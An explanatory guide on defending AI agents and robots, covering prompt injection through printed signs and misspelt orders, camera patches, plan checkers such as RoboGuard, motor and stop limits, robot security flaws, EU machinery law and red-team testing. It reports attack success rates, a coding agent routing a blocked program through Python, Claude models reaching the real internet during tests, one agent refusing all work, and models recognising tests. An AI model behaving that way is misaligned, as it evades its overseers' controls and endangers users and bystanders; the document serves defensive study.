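The firm could have the parcel robot take orders only from the warehouse app and ignore any on parcels or walls. This suits a closed storeroom, but Burbano and colleagues argue that it wouldn't work on a public road, where a car may need to obey a stranger holding a sign at roadworks. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) reports that the group plans to study how to authenticate written instructions that robots see.

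Telling a model which channel to trust isn't enough if it still receives everything in one stream. In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) tested a planner based on GPT-4o-mini that controlled several robots in a simulated kitchen. They planted hostile text in either the task or one robot's observations. Text meant for one robot could affect the others because a single model call chose actions for all of them. Giving each robot its own call reduced harmful actions but didn't eliminate them.

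The channel also has to protect the wording of the order. Puthumanaillam and colleagues used simulated tasks to test ways of cleaning up an order before it reaches the model π0.5. The last column shows how much of its normal success rate the model kept when there was no attack.

| Clean-up step | Attack success | Normal success retained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 100% |
| Standardise character codes | 92.4% | 99.7% |
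| Standardise spaces | 83.7% | 99.4% |
| Remove punctuation | 58.3% | 98.6% |
| Correct spelling | 31.8% | 96.9% |
| Replace with the closest approved task | 7.4% | 94.2% |

For a robot with a few regular jobs, the firm could go further and let staff choose the task and shelf from a menu. The app would send a task number, and software on the robot would supply the wording stored for that number. This would leave an attacker no free text to alter, but staff couldn't give the robot a new kind of job without adding it to the menu.

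### Treating text in the scene as data

Samarakoon and colleagues tested three defences against their printed notes. In the first, they instructed the model to ignore text in the scene. In the second, they asked the same model, in a separate call, whether the plan followed the original command. In the third, they covered all the text in the image before giving the image to the model.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
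|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Instruction to ignore text | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Second check of the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Covering the text | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-4o still obeyed two of the notes every time when the order included the sorting rule, despite the instruction to ignore text. Covering the text worked in all 5,400 trials, but the notes were in plain print. As with screenshots, text-recognition software may miss lettering that the model can read. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) also reports that input filtering reduced attacks through printed text, but it tested this on smart glasses.

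The parcel robot has to read address labels, so it can't work with all text covered. A separate program could read the label and return only a parcel number, so a note about the street door couldn't affect the plan. The software would then look up the number in the firm's records to find the right shelf.

The robot should still respond to some text, such as a "wet floor" sign. A sensible rule is to let text in the scene make the robot stop and ask, but not change its destination or convince it that something is safe. An attacker could still waste the firm's time with false warnings under this rule. A drone that has to land on a roof can't wait for an answer, so it needs to judge the roof with other sensors and ignore a sign that says "Safe to land".

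### Cross-checking the camera

Wang and colleagues' defence, published in November 2026, compares the camera image with the sensors in the robot's joints. From the joint angles, the arm's known shape and the camera's position, a program calculates where the arm should appear in the image. It then examines the model's internal features to find which parts of the image the model treats as the robot. The mismatch is

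D = √(Σ p_k × d_k²)

where p_k is the share of robot-like evidence in image region k, and d_k is the distance from that region to the nearest place where the arm should be. If all the evidence lies on the real arm, D is zero. If 20% of it lies on a patch ten regions away, D is √(0.2 × 100), or about 4.5. When D is too high, the program hides the suspicious regions from the model.

With this defence, OpenVLA's simulated success rate against the patches rose from 10% or less to between 42% and 75%. On the real arm, the program detected the patch in all 20 trials, and the robot completed 16 of them, compared with 5 without the defence. Wang and colleagues also designed patches to evade the detector, and found that the harder a patch was to detect, the less it disrupted the robot. They tested these evasive patches only with OpenVLA on one simulated task set.

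The check can miss a readable sign or a patch that makes one parcel look like another, because either can leave the model's view of the arm intact. The method also needs a calibrated camera, trustworthy joint sensors and access to the model's internals.

### Masks that cover the patch

A defender can protect against a patch without detecting it. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) covers different squares of the image in turn and compares the actions the model proposes. The squares overlap enough that any patch below a set size fits inside at least one of them. *CertVLA* certifies an action proposed with one square covered only if also covering any second square barely changes that action. One of those second squares must hide the patch, so the certified action is close to one that the patch couldn't influence.

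In simulation, four models completed an average of 83.5% to 94.0% of tasks despite patches, and 61.8% to 94.0% with every decision certified. On a real arm, the model completed nine of ten trials without a patch, four with one, and six with both the patch and the defence. Only three were fully certified. The gain from four to six could easily be due to chance.

The certificate doesn't guarantee that the action is safe, since the model can make a mistake even when no patch is present. The researchers also set the test so that up to half of all harmless runs could fail it. A firm that stopped the robot at every failure might interrupt as many as half of its harmless jobs. The method is also slow, because with 64 squares the model has to run at least 65 times to certify a single decision.

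### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, developers add attacked examples to a model's training data. Lu and colleagues did this for the camera attacks in *Phantom Menace* and tested the retrained models against medium-strength attacks, in simulation only. The models' success rate without attacks fell by about 3% on average.

The benefit of training depended on the attack. Against ultrasound blur, OpenVLA's average success rate rose from almost zero to 44%, but against projected images it rose only from 42% to 45%. The training used the same six attack types as the test, so the results don't show how the models would handle a new kind of attack. Training is still worth trying for a robot that often faces glare or blurred images, but it can't replace stopping the robot when its camera fails.

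### Checking the plan against rules

If a planner writes its plan in a fixed format, an ordinary program can check it. In the fruit-sorting test, each plan named an item and a basket, so a program with a list of fruits could reject any plan to put a banana in the red basket. Samarakoon and colleagues used a model for their second check instead, and some notes that mentioned safety or authority got past it. A note couldn't influence a fixed rule this way, but the rule would still fail if the planner named the wrong item.

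For the parcel robot, the program would check the plan's parcel number and shelf against the firm's records. It would reject the street door because no parcel belongs there. Burbano and colleagues argue that a robot should also consider whether an instruction suits its surroundings and mission, which requires information beyond the sign. In the robot-car test, a distance sensor could have shown that the way ahead was blocked, and a rule could have kept the car from following the order to proceed.

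A misspelt order can make a robot controlled by a vision-language-action model move a bowl towards a plate instead of the stove, even when a person could still read the misspelt word as "stove". To prevent this, a separate program would have to identify the correct destination from the original order, track where the arm is heading, and stop it if the two differ. Controls on the motors can limit the robot's speed, force and range even if that program fails.

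## Limiting a robot's motion and remote access

The software and hardware that drive a robot's motors are the last protection against a bad decision by its model. The model requests a movement, and a separate controller carries out only as much of it as the controller's limits allow. A speed limit in that controller applies whether the request resulted from a sign, a misspelt order or the model's own mistake. The invoice firm's parcel robot shares a storeroom with staff, so it needs limits on its speed, its force and the area it may enter. It also needs a way to stop that doesn't depend on the model.

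### Speed, force and distance

*ANNIE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) translates ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work near people, into three conditions that a program can test at every step.

| Condition | Formula | What the controller must measure |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous tool stays away from people | distance(tool, person) > D | Where every person is |
| The tool and the objects around it move slowly enough | v_tool ≤ V₁ and v_object ≤ V₂ | Joint speeds and the motion of objects |
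| The robot touches nothing forbidden | touched ∩ forbidden = ∅ | What each object is |

Huang and colleagues then altered the camera input of two models that control robot arms, ACT and Baku. On average, these attacks broke the distance condition in 52% of cases, the speed condition in 67% and the contact condition in 50%. A firm therefore can't assume that a model will stay within safe limits just because it did so in training.

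The tool's speed is the easiest of these conditions to enforce from outside the model, because it comes from the joint sensors, which a sticker in front of the camera doesn't affect. The distance condition is only as reliable as the sensor that detects people, so the firm should use a laser scanner or similar device that feeds the motor controller directly. The contact condition is the weakest because something has to recognise each object before the limit can be applied.

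ISO/TS 15066 describes four ways for a robot to work near people:

| Way of working | What the robot does | Possible use for the parcel robot |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored stop | Stops when a person enters its area and resumes after they leave | Lifting heavy parcels |
| Hand guiding | Moves as a person leads it with a control device | Showing it a new shelf |
| Speed and separation monitoring | Slows down as a person comes closer | Driving between shelves |
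| Power and force limiting | May touch a person, but only gently | Handing over a small parcel |

Limiting force isn't enough if the robot holds something sharp, since a knife can injure someone with very little pressure. Huang and colleagues therefore put tools such as knives and welding torches in their strictest category, which requires a minimum distance.

The controller should also reject any movement that would take the robot outside its permitted area. A collision check compares the planned path with a map of the room. It can miss a person who walks in after the map was last updated, so the robot has to keep measuring its surroundings as it moves.

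### How far a robot travels before it stops

A robot keeps moving at full speed until its sensors and software react, and then it needs room to brake. Its stopping distance is

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, t the delay before braking starts and a the deceleration. For a robot that moves at 1 m/s, takes 0.5 seconds to react and brakes at 2 m/s²:

d = 1 × 0.5 + 1² / (2 × 2) = 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 m

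Two-thirds of that distance comes from the delay. If the robot had to wait two seconds for a model's stop command, it would travel 2.25 metres. A simple scanner that triggers the brakes in 0.1 seconds would cut the distance to 0.35 metres.

Braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 2 m/s and with the original delay, the robot needs 2 metres to stop. A heavy load can also weaken the braking. If the robot decelerates at 1 m/s² instead of 2, it needs a metre to stop from 1 m/s, so the firm should measure stopping distances with the heaviest parcel on board.

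The safe distance also depends on how fast people move. Safety engineers often assume a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, so a person walking towards the robot in the example covers 1.6 metres in the one second it takes to stop. The robot therefore has to start braking when that person is at least 2.35 metres away, plus a margin for sensor error.

The controller can also use the formula in reverse to find the highest safe speed for the space available:

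v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at

With 0.4 metres of clear floor before a fixed shelf, the robot's speed limit is about 0.61 m/s. The controller can recalculate this limit many times a second without calling the model.

### A stop that doesn't pass through the model

An emergency stop button should act on the motor drives through its own circuit. If the button only sends a message to the robot's main computer, it fails when that computer freezes or is under an attacker's control. The firm can test this by freezing the main computer, turning off the Wi-Fi and pressing the button while the robot moves slowly in an empty area.

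Staff should also be able to stop the robot by saying "stop", but they still need the button because a noisy room can drown out the word and the robot may take a second or more to recognise it.

Cutting power immediately suits a small wheeled robot whose brakes engage automatically. A humanoid needs power to balance, so cutting it could make the robot fall on the person who pressed the stop button. It may have to kneel or sit before its motors switch off, which takes time, and people need to stay further away until then.

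However the robot stops, releasing the button shouldn't restart it. Someone should first check the area and then give a separate command to resume.

### RoboGuard: checking a plan against formal rules

Motor limits can't stop a harmful plan that uses only slow, gentle movements. For example, a robot moving at 0.1 m/s can block a fire exit without touching anyone. If the robot's language model writes its plan as a list of named steps, a program can check the plan before the robot moves.

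*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes such a checker, RoboGuard. Before the robot starts work, its owner writes general rules in plain language and lists the robot's functions. As the robot explores, it builds a map of places, objects and the routes between them. RoboGuard then works in two stages.

In the first stage, a language model applies each general rule to the current map. This model never sees the user's request, so a persuasive user can't talk it out of a rule. It writes its conclusions in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must always, never or eventually happen. Suppose the parcel robot's rules include "keep emergency exits clear" and the map shows a fire exit. The model might write

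G ¬goto(fire_exit)

where G means "always" and ¬ means "not". RoboGuard joins the results for all n rules into one requirement:

φ_safe = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ

In the second stage, ordinary software turns the requirement into a small state machine and checks the plan against it one step at a time. If the plan is "go to the aisle, go to the fire exit, put down the parcel", the second step breaks the rule. Ravichandran and colleagues aim to follow the user's wishes as far as safety allows, but their published algorithm returns either the whole plan or the safety requirement alone, so one forbidden step causes the rest of the plan to be discarded too.

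RoboGuard was tested on a simulated robot with three rules: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone and avoid hazardous areas. Each attack was used to request seven kinds of harm, such as blocking an exit or knocking a shelf onto someone, in 210 trials. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each attack succeeded. RoboPAIR is the 2024 automated search for harmful prompts.

| Attack | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
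|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Request inside a standard jailbreak text | 82.3 | 0.9 |
| RoboPAIR, prepared against the unprotected robot | 92.3 | 2.3 |
| RoboPAIR, adapting to RoboGuard's responses | – | 2.5 |
| RoboPAIR, with access to RoboGuard's internal state | – | 5.2 |

RoboGuard didn't block any of the ten kinds of harmless task in the test. On a real wheeled robot, the RoboPAIR attack succeeded in all 35 attempts without RoboGuard and in none with it. If the attempts were independent, the attack's true success rate against RoboGuard could still be up to about 8%.

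Each check took one model call and about 4,330 tokens, while preparing an attack took 15 calls and between 20,000 and 53,000 tokens. Ravichandran and colleagues see this difference as an extra burden on attackers, but an attacker can reuse a prompt that works, and the owner pays for every check. A model call is also far too slow to replace a scanner that triggers the brakes.

The checker depends heavily on the model in its first stage. When the researchers stopped that model from reasoning step by step, the attack success rate in one set of tests rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. When they also made its output more random, the rate reached 25.7%. Both the planner and the checker ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so a current model would probably write better rules.

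Ravichandran and colleagues also prove that the second stage always returns a plan that meets the formal requirement. The proof doesn't cover anything the requirement leaves out. In some failed trials, the model didn't treat a hammer as a possible weapon. A wrong map causes similar failures. If a misleading sign causes the robot to record the fire exit as a shelf, the rule about exits won't be applied to it.

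RoboGuard works on plans made of steps such as goto(fire_exit). It can't check the stream of small movements that a vision-language-action model produces, and the RoboGuard paper acknowledges that temporal logic may not suit dangers that depend on how the robot moves. A robot with this kind of checker still needs the speed and distance limits.

### Moving while someone is still speaking

A robot can leave room for spoken corrections by planning more motion than it immediately carries out. Xu and colleagues describe this approach in MIRA, a 2026 system for robot companions. On an Astribot S1 robot, MIRA predicts a long stretch of motion but sends only a short part of it to the motors, with checks on joint limits and collisions. If the person interrupts, the software can discard the motion it hasn't sent.

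Suppose the parcel robot plans two seconds of movement and releases 0.2 seconds at a time. These figures are illustrative. The owner says, "Take this to the front desk, no, to shelf four." When "no" arrives, at most 0.2 seconds of the old movement remains. If the motors have to finish whatever they receive, a released stretch of h seconds adds v × h to the stopping distance:

d = v × (h + t) + v² / (2a)

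At 1 m/s, with the same delay and braking as before, the robot travels up to 0.95 metres. If the software had released all two seconds of motion at once, the robot could have travelled 2.75 metres. An emergency stop should override even the motion already released.

The evidence for MIRA covers gestures that accompany speech, where a cancelled movement does little harm. Xu and colleagues point out that this evidence doesn't show whether the robot checks a speaker's authority or confirms the result of an action. I would limit the parcel robot's early movements to actions such as turning towards the shelves, and delay grasping and lifting until the order is complete.

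*EarlyCommit* (2026) chooses after each word whether to commit, wait or ask. In its example, a person asks for "the red cup" and then keeps describing it for another four seconds. If there is only one red cup on the table, the robot can start reaching at the word "cup". *Premover* (2026) also starts before the instruction ends, but it assumes that the task won't change, so it doesn't cover corrections made after the robot has started.

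A robot can't always stop safely in the middle of a task. *CIRRA* (2026), which runs on a Unitree G1 humanoid, labels each skill by whether a new order may interrupt it immediately, only at a safe point, or not at all. Walking can always be interrupted, but stopping a hand movement at the wrong moment can make the robot drop an object. These labels should apply only to changes of task, and the emergency stop must still work during a skill that new orders can't interrupt.

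### Who can reach the robot

The main practical reason to keep the stop circuit and the strictest motor limits on separate hardware is that an intruder who controls the robot's main computer can switch off any limits that run on it. In *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026), Olivier Laflamme, a security researcher who took full control of a Unitree G1 EDU, warns that an intruder could "disable collision detection and other safety checks" on a robot that weighs about 90 pounds.

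#### Wireless set-up

Many robots use Bluetooth to join their owner's Wi-Fi network for the first time. In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in this function that let a stranger within Bluetooth range take over Unitree's Go2 and B2 robot dogs and its G1 and H1 humanoids, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. The researchers warned that one compromised robot could compromise others nearby.

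Makris and Finisterre had contacted Unitree in May, and they report that the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) had reported in April on a different flaw in a Unitree robot. The company said then that its newer models, including the Go2 and the humanoids, were more secure and unaffected. They were unaffected by that flaw, but that did not rule out other flaws.

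As a temporary measure, the robot-security specialist Víctor Mayoral-Vilches advised owners to put the robots on an isolated Wi-Fi network and turn Bluetooth off. A better design would enable the set-up function only for a few minutes after someone presses a button on the robot.

#### Cloud accounts

Laflamme's 2026 attack also began over Bluetooth, but it relied on Unitree's cloud service too. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) explains that the service checked whether a request came from a valid account, but not whether that account owned the robot. The Instagram takeovers also depended on a missing check outside the AI model.

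Unitree added the ownership check in July, before Laflamme published, but took longer to update the robot's own software. *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, rates the Bluetooth flaw as high severity and lists versions up to 1.5.2 as affected. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September. That version reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme hasn't tested it. He praised Unitree's response this time. Laflamme showed the attack spreading between two robots in one room, so nobody knows how far it would spread through a warehouse.

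The same article describes a flaw in Shark's robot vacuums. Each vacuum had a digital certificate for the cloud service, but someone with one vacuum's certificate could use it to send commands to others. A researcher used the flaw to control a second vacuum that he owned. On models with the right hardware, he could also get the live camera picture and the map of the home. SharkNinja fixed the problem on its servers in July 2026. A robot's credentials should work only for that robot, so that an intruder who gets into one machine cannot use them to control others.

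#### Remote operation and updates

A remote operator needs their own login, and the robot should show people nearby that someone is controlling it from elsewhere. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that anyone on the internal Wi-Fi of Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces use, could watch its cameras and steer it without logging in. Another flaw could let an attacker on the network cut off the real operator and keep them from regaining control. INCIBE listed no fix. An emergency stop in the operator's app would be useless once the operator was cut off, so someone on site needs a physical one.

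Software updates can replace the limits on a robot. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) records that an outsider could alter Unitree's update files and the robots would still accept them. The problem appeared to affect every model the company sold in February 2026, although nobody had publicly documented a way to get an altered file into the update process. A robot should accept only updates with a digital signature that the maker alone can produce. After each update, the firm should repeat its stopping tests before people work near the robot again.

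Data can also leave the robot without a break-in. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) found that a Unitree humanoid sent information about its state and sensors to outside servers without the user's explicit consent. Keeping the robot on an isolated network that permits only the connections it needs limits both these transfers and intrusion.

Security varies widely between makers. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) describes Boston Dynamics' Spot as a widely accepted benchmark among four-legged robots. In December 2026, security researchers published a database of 255 known robot-specific flaws. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., attackers could exploit 65.5% of them over a network without a login or user action, and only 49.8% had a confirmed fix. Researchers study cheap, popular robots most closely, so these figures don't show which makers are safest. Before buying, the firm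 should ask how long the maker will supply security updates and how quickly it fixed its last serious flaw.

### Permissions by person and place

In a shared building, whether an order is acceptable depends on who gives it and where the robot is. The parcel firm might set these permissions:

| Person | In the storeroom | In the public corridor | From elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse staff | Start approved jobs | Send the robot through at low speed | Nothing |
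| Technician on site | Move the arm slowly by hand control | Move the robot out of the way | Read the logs |
| Maker's support staff | Nothing | Nothing | Read the logs; move the robot only while someone on site holds down an enabling switch |
| Visitor | Stop the robot | Stop the robot | Nothing |

Everyone in the building may stop the robot, but only staff and technicians may restart it. Changing the speed limits or the permitted area should require a separate permission and a person on site, because those changes affect every later job.

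The software should check permissions again whenever the robot crosses into a new area. An order that was acceptable in the storeroom might take the robot into the corridor, where visitors walk. The robot then follows the strictest limit that applies:

v_max = min(v_person, v_place, v_clearance)

If the staff member may run the robot at up to 1 m/s, the corridor allows 0.8 m/s and the clear floor ahead allows 0.61 m/s, the robot's speed limit is the lowest of these, 0.61 m/s.

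A home needs similar distinctions, although the roles are less formal. A child might be allowed to ask the robot for a toy from the living room but not for anything from the kitchen. A carer's access could end with each visit, and the robot might need an adult's approval to enter a bedroom with its camera on. For riskier permissions, the family could require approval on a phone.

### Safety standards and EU law

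The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which ISO revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the complete installation, including the tool, the task and the surrounding space. The revision includes much of ISO/TS 15066 and adds cybersecurity requirements where an attack could affect people's safety. A safe arm can still be part of an unsafe installation, so the parcel firm can't rely on the maker's certificate alone. ISO 10218 doesn't cover home robots.

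Humanoids fit the existing rules poorly because cutting their power can make them fall. ISO has been drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must balance actively. Until that standard is finished, buyers should ask the maker to demonstrate what the robot does when someone presses the stop button while it is walking with a load.

Standards are generally voluntary, but the EU Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, is law. It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006, which covers machines that reach the market before then. The new regulation contains explicit requirements on cybersecurity:

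- Connecting another device to the machine, directly or remotely, must not create a dangerous situation.
- The maker must protect safety-critical software and data against accidental and deliberate corruption.
- The machine must be able to show which safety software it has installed, and must record evidence of any intervention in that software.
- Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard.

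The regulation also requires that a machine with "self-evolving behaviour" not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and that people be able to correct it at all times. The maker must enable the recording of safety-related decisions made by software-based safety systems and keep each record for a year. If a machine-learning component with self-evolving behaviour performs a safety function, such as detecting people so that the robot stops, an independent body must assess it before sale.

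It is unclear whether the wording covers a model that learned during development but no longer changes after sale. A maker can reduce this uncertainty by keeping the safety function out of the model, for example by using a conventional scanner and a fixed speed limit.

A business that changes its robot in a way the maker didn't plan for can also take on the maker's legal obligations for the affected part, if the change creates a new hazard that requires further protective measures. The regulation covers digital changes as well as physical ones, so the parcel firm should get the maker's written agreement before it installs a different model or raises the speed limit.

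## Testing the agent and responding when it fails

A new model, a software update or a redesigned website can break a control that used to work, so the owner should test the whole agent before it starts work and again after each change. The test has to measure task success and false alarms as well as attack success, because an agent could block every attack by refusing every task.

### A test for the invoice firm

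The firm starts by writing down what the attacker can do. For an invoice agent, the attacker might be anyone who can email the firm but can't install software on its computers. Next, it lists the effects it wants to guard against, such as a payment to an unknown account or a customer list leaving the firm, and writes a check for each. Each check should read the system where the effect would occur, such as the test bank's ledger. A tester shouldn't accept an agent's refusal as proof that no payment went out, just as Zhu and Wang don't accept an agent's success message as proof of a payment.

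The agent then works in a safe copy of the firm's systems, a virtual machine with the same programs, invented customers, a pretend bank and a mail server that delivers nothing outside. Restoring the machine from a snapshot after each run keeps one run from affecting the next.

The firm has to confirm that the copy is cut off. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes how Claude models reached the internet during security tests and got into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it.

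The UK AI Security Institute deliberately left internet access on in a separate test of Claude Mythos 5. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). These were all hacking exercises without the usual safeguards, so an invoice agent is much less likely to do the same. But the firm can easily check for the configuration error by running a small program inside the copy that tries to reach an outside address. Testing should start only if that attempt fails.

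The firm needs several kinds of task:

| Task | Example | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | File 20 invoices and draft replies | Task success, false alarms |
| Harmless but suspicious | A known supplier asks the firm to use a new form | False alarms |
| Easy to get wrong | Two suppliers have almost the same name | Misoperation without an attacker |
| Hostile | An email asks for payment to a new account | Attack success, and whether the real work still gets done |
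| Blocked route | The "Pay" button is disabled, but the payment command works | Whether the agent finds another way to pay |

The firm should run the hostile tasks with each control on and then off. Otherwise it can't tell whether the control stopped an attack or the model would have ignored the attack anyway.

The tester can play recorded calls to a voice agent whose tools are connected to the pretend bank. Testing a robot can start in a simulator, but the robot then needs trials at low speed in an empty area.

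### RedTeamCUA

*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tests agents against attacks that begin on a website and do damage on the user's computer. The agent works on an Ubuntu desktop in a virtual machine, connected to private copies of a forum, a file-sharing service and a workplace chat. The user gives the agent an ordinary task, such as installing a program by following advice on the forum. The attacker can write only where any user could, in a comment, a message or a shared file, whereas VPI-Bench also used pop-ups.

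The test combines nine user goals with 24 attacker goals, which include stealing files, deleting data and shutting down services. Each pair has four versions, because the user's request can be vague or detailed and the attack can be in plain language or code. This gives 864 cases.

A script inspects the result to decide whether the attack succeeded. Liao and colleagues also report an attempt rate, the share of cases in which a model judged that the agent tried to carry out the attack. GPT-4o tried in 92.5% of cases and succeeded in 66.2%. When the attack was to steal files through the forum, it tried in 88% of cases but never succeeded.

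Most of the tests began with the hostile page already open, so that an agent couldn't appear safe because it failed to find the page. Liao and colleagues then ran 50 high-risk cases from the beginning of the task. The attack success rate against Claude 3.7 Sonnet on these cases was 100% with the page already open and 50% from the beginning of the task. A firm needs to test with the page open to learn how its agent reacts to an attack, and to test the whole task to estimate how often an attack would cause harm in practice.

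Newer models weren't always safer. When the agent started from the beginning of the task, attacks succeeded in 60% of the high-risk cases against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 83% against Claude Opus 4.5. Both models were better than earlier ones at reaching the page and finishing the harmful task. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, recognised the attack in 25 of the 50 cases and carried it out in the other 25. Liao and colleagues chose these 50 cases because the attacks in them had worked most often, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use.

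The results for all 864 cases also need careful interpretation, because each case ran three times and counted as a successful attack if any run succeeded. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's computer-use version scored 42.9% this way. Its single-run rate could be from 14.3%, if each successful attack worked only once in three runs, to 42.9%, if each worked every time.

Operator, OpenAI's 2025 browser agent, had the lowest rate at 7.6%, assuming that a person refuses whenever it asks for confirmation during an attack. When the testers approved every request, the rate rose to 30.9%. The higher figure may be closer to what a busy user would experience, since only 13.6% of the testers in Anthropic's approval experiment refused a dangerous command.

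### Looking for another route after a block

In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the security settings of six coding agents in 2,500 trials, all with the model GLM-5.2. They turned one setting on or off at a time and checked separately for useful work and for the attack's effects.

In one task, hostile text in the project presented an unauthorised program as a required check. Qwen Code, one of the six agents, could run only commands on an approved list, and the list blocked the program. The agent then ran it through Python, which was on the list. The run still passed all six checks for useful work, so a tester who looked only at the finished job would have missed the attack. In another run, the agent did the same job without running the program.

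| Setting turned on | Attack success, off → on | Useful work, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |
| List of permitted commands | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
| List of forbidden commands | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |
| Limits on folders | 95.0% → 46.9% | 81.6% → 81.9% |
| Automatic approval | 29.2% → 95.6% | 77.1% → 95.4% |

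Each rate is the share of checks passed. Rates are comparable only within a row because each row uses different tasks. Network isolation reduced useful work so much because many of the tasks needed the network. Forbidding commands improved the work, partly because some reports no longer contained a secret key that made them invalid. In the last row, "off" means a second model reviewed the agent's requests, so the rate might have been different with a human reviewer.

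The averages also don't show how widely results differed between products. Limits on folders cut attack success from 100% to zero in Codex CLI but left it at 97.5% in Claude Code. When Zhu and colleagues marked a project as untrusted, Gemini CLI refused to start in all 40 trials, so no attacks succeeded but it did no useful work either.

The study covers coding agents, but the invoice firm can use the same method. The firm can block the "Pay" button, give the agent an overdue invoice and watch the test ledger for a payment by any route.

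### What an attack rate means

Anthropic's May 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.7 were about 0.1% for a single attempt and 5% to 6% after 100 adaptive ones. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance, the chance of at least one success in 100 would be

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

The 9.5% estimate doesn't match the measured figure because real attempts don't all have the same chance of success. If a few tasks are easy to attack and the rest are nearly impossible, most successes fall on the same few tasks, and the figure for 100 attempts drops below 9.5%. An attacker who learns from each failure raises the figure. Rounding also contributes, since a success rate of "about 0.1%" per attempt could be anything from 0.05% to 0.15%, which gives 5% to 14% over 100 attempts.

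Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 shows how successful attacks can cluster. In a computer-use test, an automated attacker made 200 attempts on each of 14 scenarios. Against Claude Opus 5, five of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, five successes would fall across about four scenarios on average.

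Claude Opus 4.6 shows the same effect at higher rates. VentureBeat gives its single-attempt rate in a graphical interface as 17.8%. If attempts were independent, that would imply 86% after ten attempts, but the measured rate after 200 was 78.6%.

The September card also contains newer figures for Fable 5.1. These are the results without Anthropic's extra protection against prompt injection, except in the third row:

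| Test | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Whole screen, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browser, 10 attempts per scenario | 2.64% | 10 of 110 |
| Browser with auto mode | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Coding, 200 attempts per scenario | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |

In the first row, two of the 14 scenarios failed despite the 0.07% rate. With so few scenarios, the true share of failures could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 43%. The second column is the relevant one for an owner whose agent reads email from strangers, because an attacker can keep trying. However, the attacker in the whole-screen and coding tests could practise on the test scenarios themselves, which a real attacker usually can't do.

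The last two rows show how much a rate depends on the attacker. Every successful attack in the last row came through Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that takes over when a safety classifier blocks Fable 5.1. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A firm should therefore test the complete product, including any backup model. Fable 5.2 came out in November, so a firm using it needs new figures.

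A rate can also change because the test changed. The Decoder reported a 2.0% success rate against Opus 5 after 15 attempts in Gray Swan's test. After the test gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, the September card listed 4.8% for the same model. The meaning of a rate also depends on what it counts. Anthropic's 1.4% for Opus 4.5 in a browser is the share of attacks the model encountered that succeeded. The attacker had 100 attempts per environment, but the figure doesn't measure the chance that at least one of them succeeds.

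#### Zero failures

A perfect score still leaves room for failures. Xu's pre-click check stopped all 180 attacks in one test. To find the highest failure rate that fits this result at the usual 95% confidence level, the tester solves

(1 − p)¹⁸⁰ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 1.7%. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of trials. For the 110 browser scenarios without a successful attack, it gives about 2.7%.

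The formula assumes independent trials, but Xu ran only 12 different set-ups, 15 times each. If a set-up always gives the same result, the test has only 12 independent trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 22%. Testing new set-ups is therefore more useful than repeating old ones. To show that the failure rate is below 0.1%, the firm would need about 3,000 different trials without a failure. Most firms can't run that many, so they also need a payment limit at the bank.

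### When the model suspects a test

Like GPT-6 Astra, Claude Mythos 5.2 can recognise tests. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that the model's output mentions suspected testing more often than that of other recent Claude models, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

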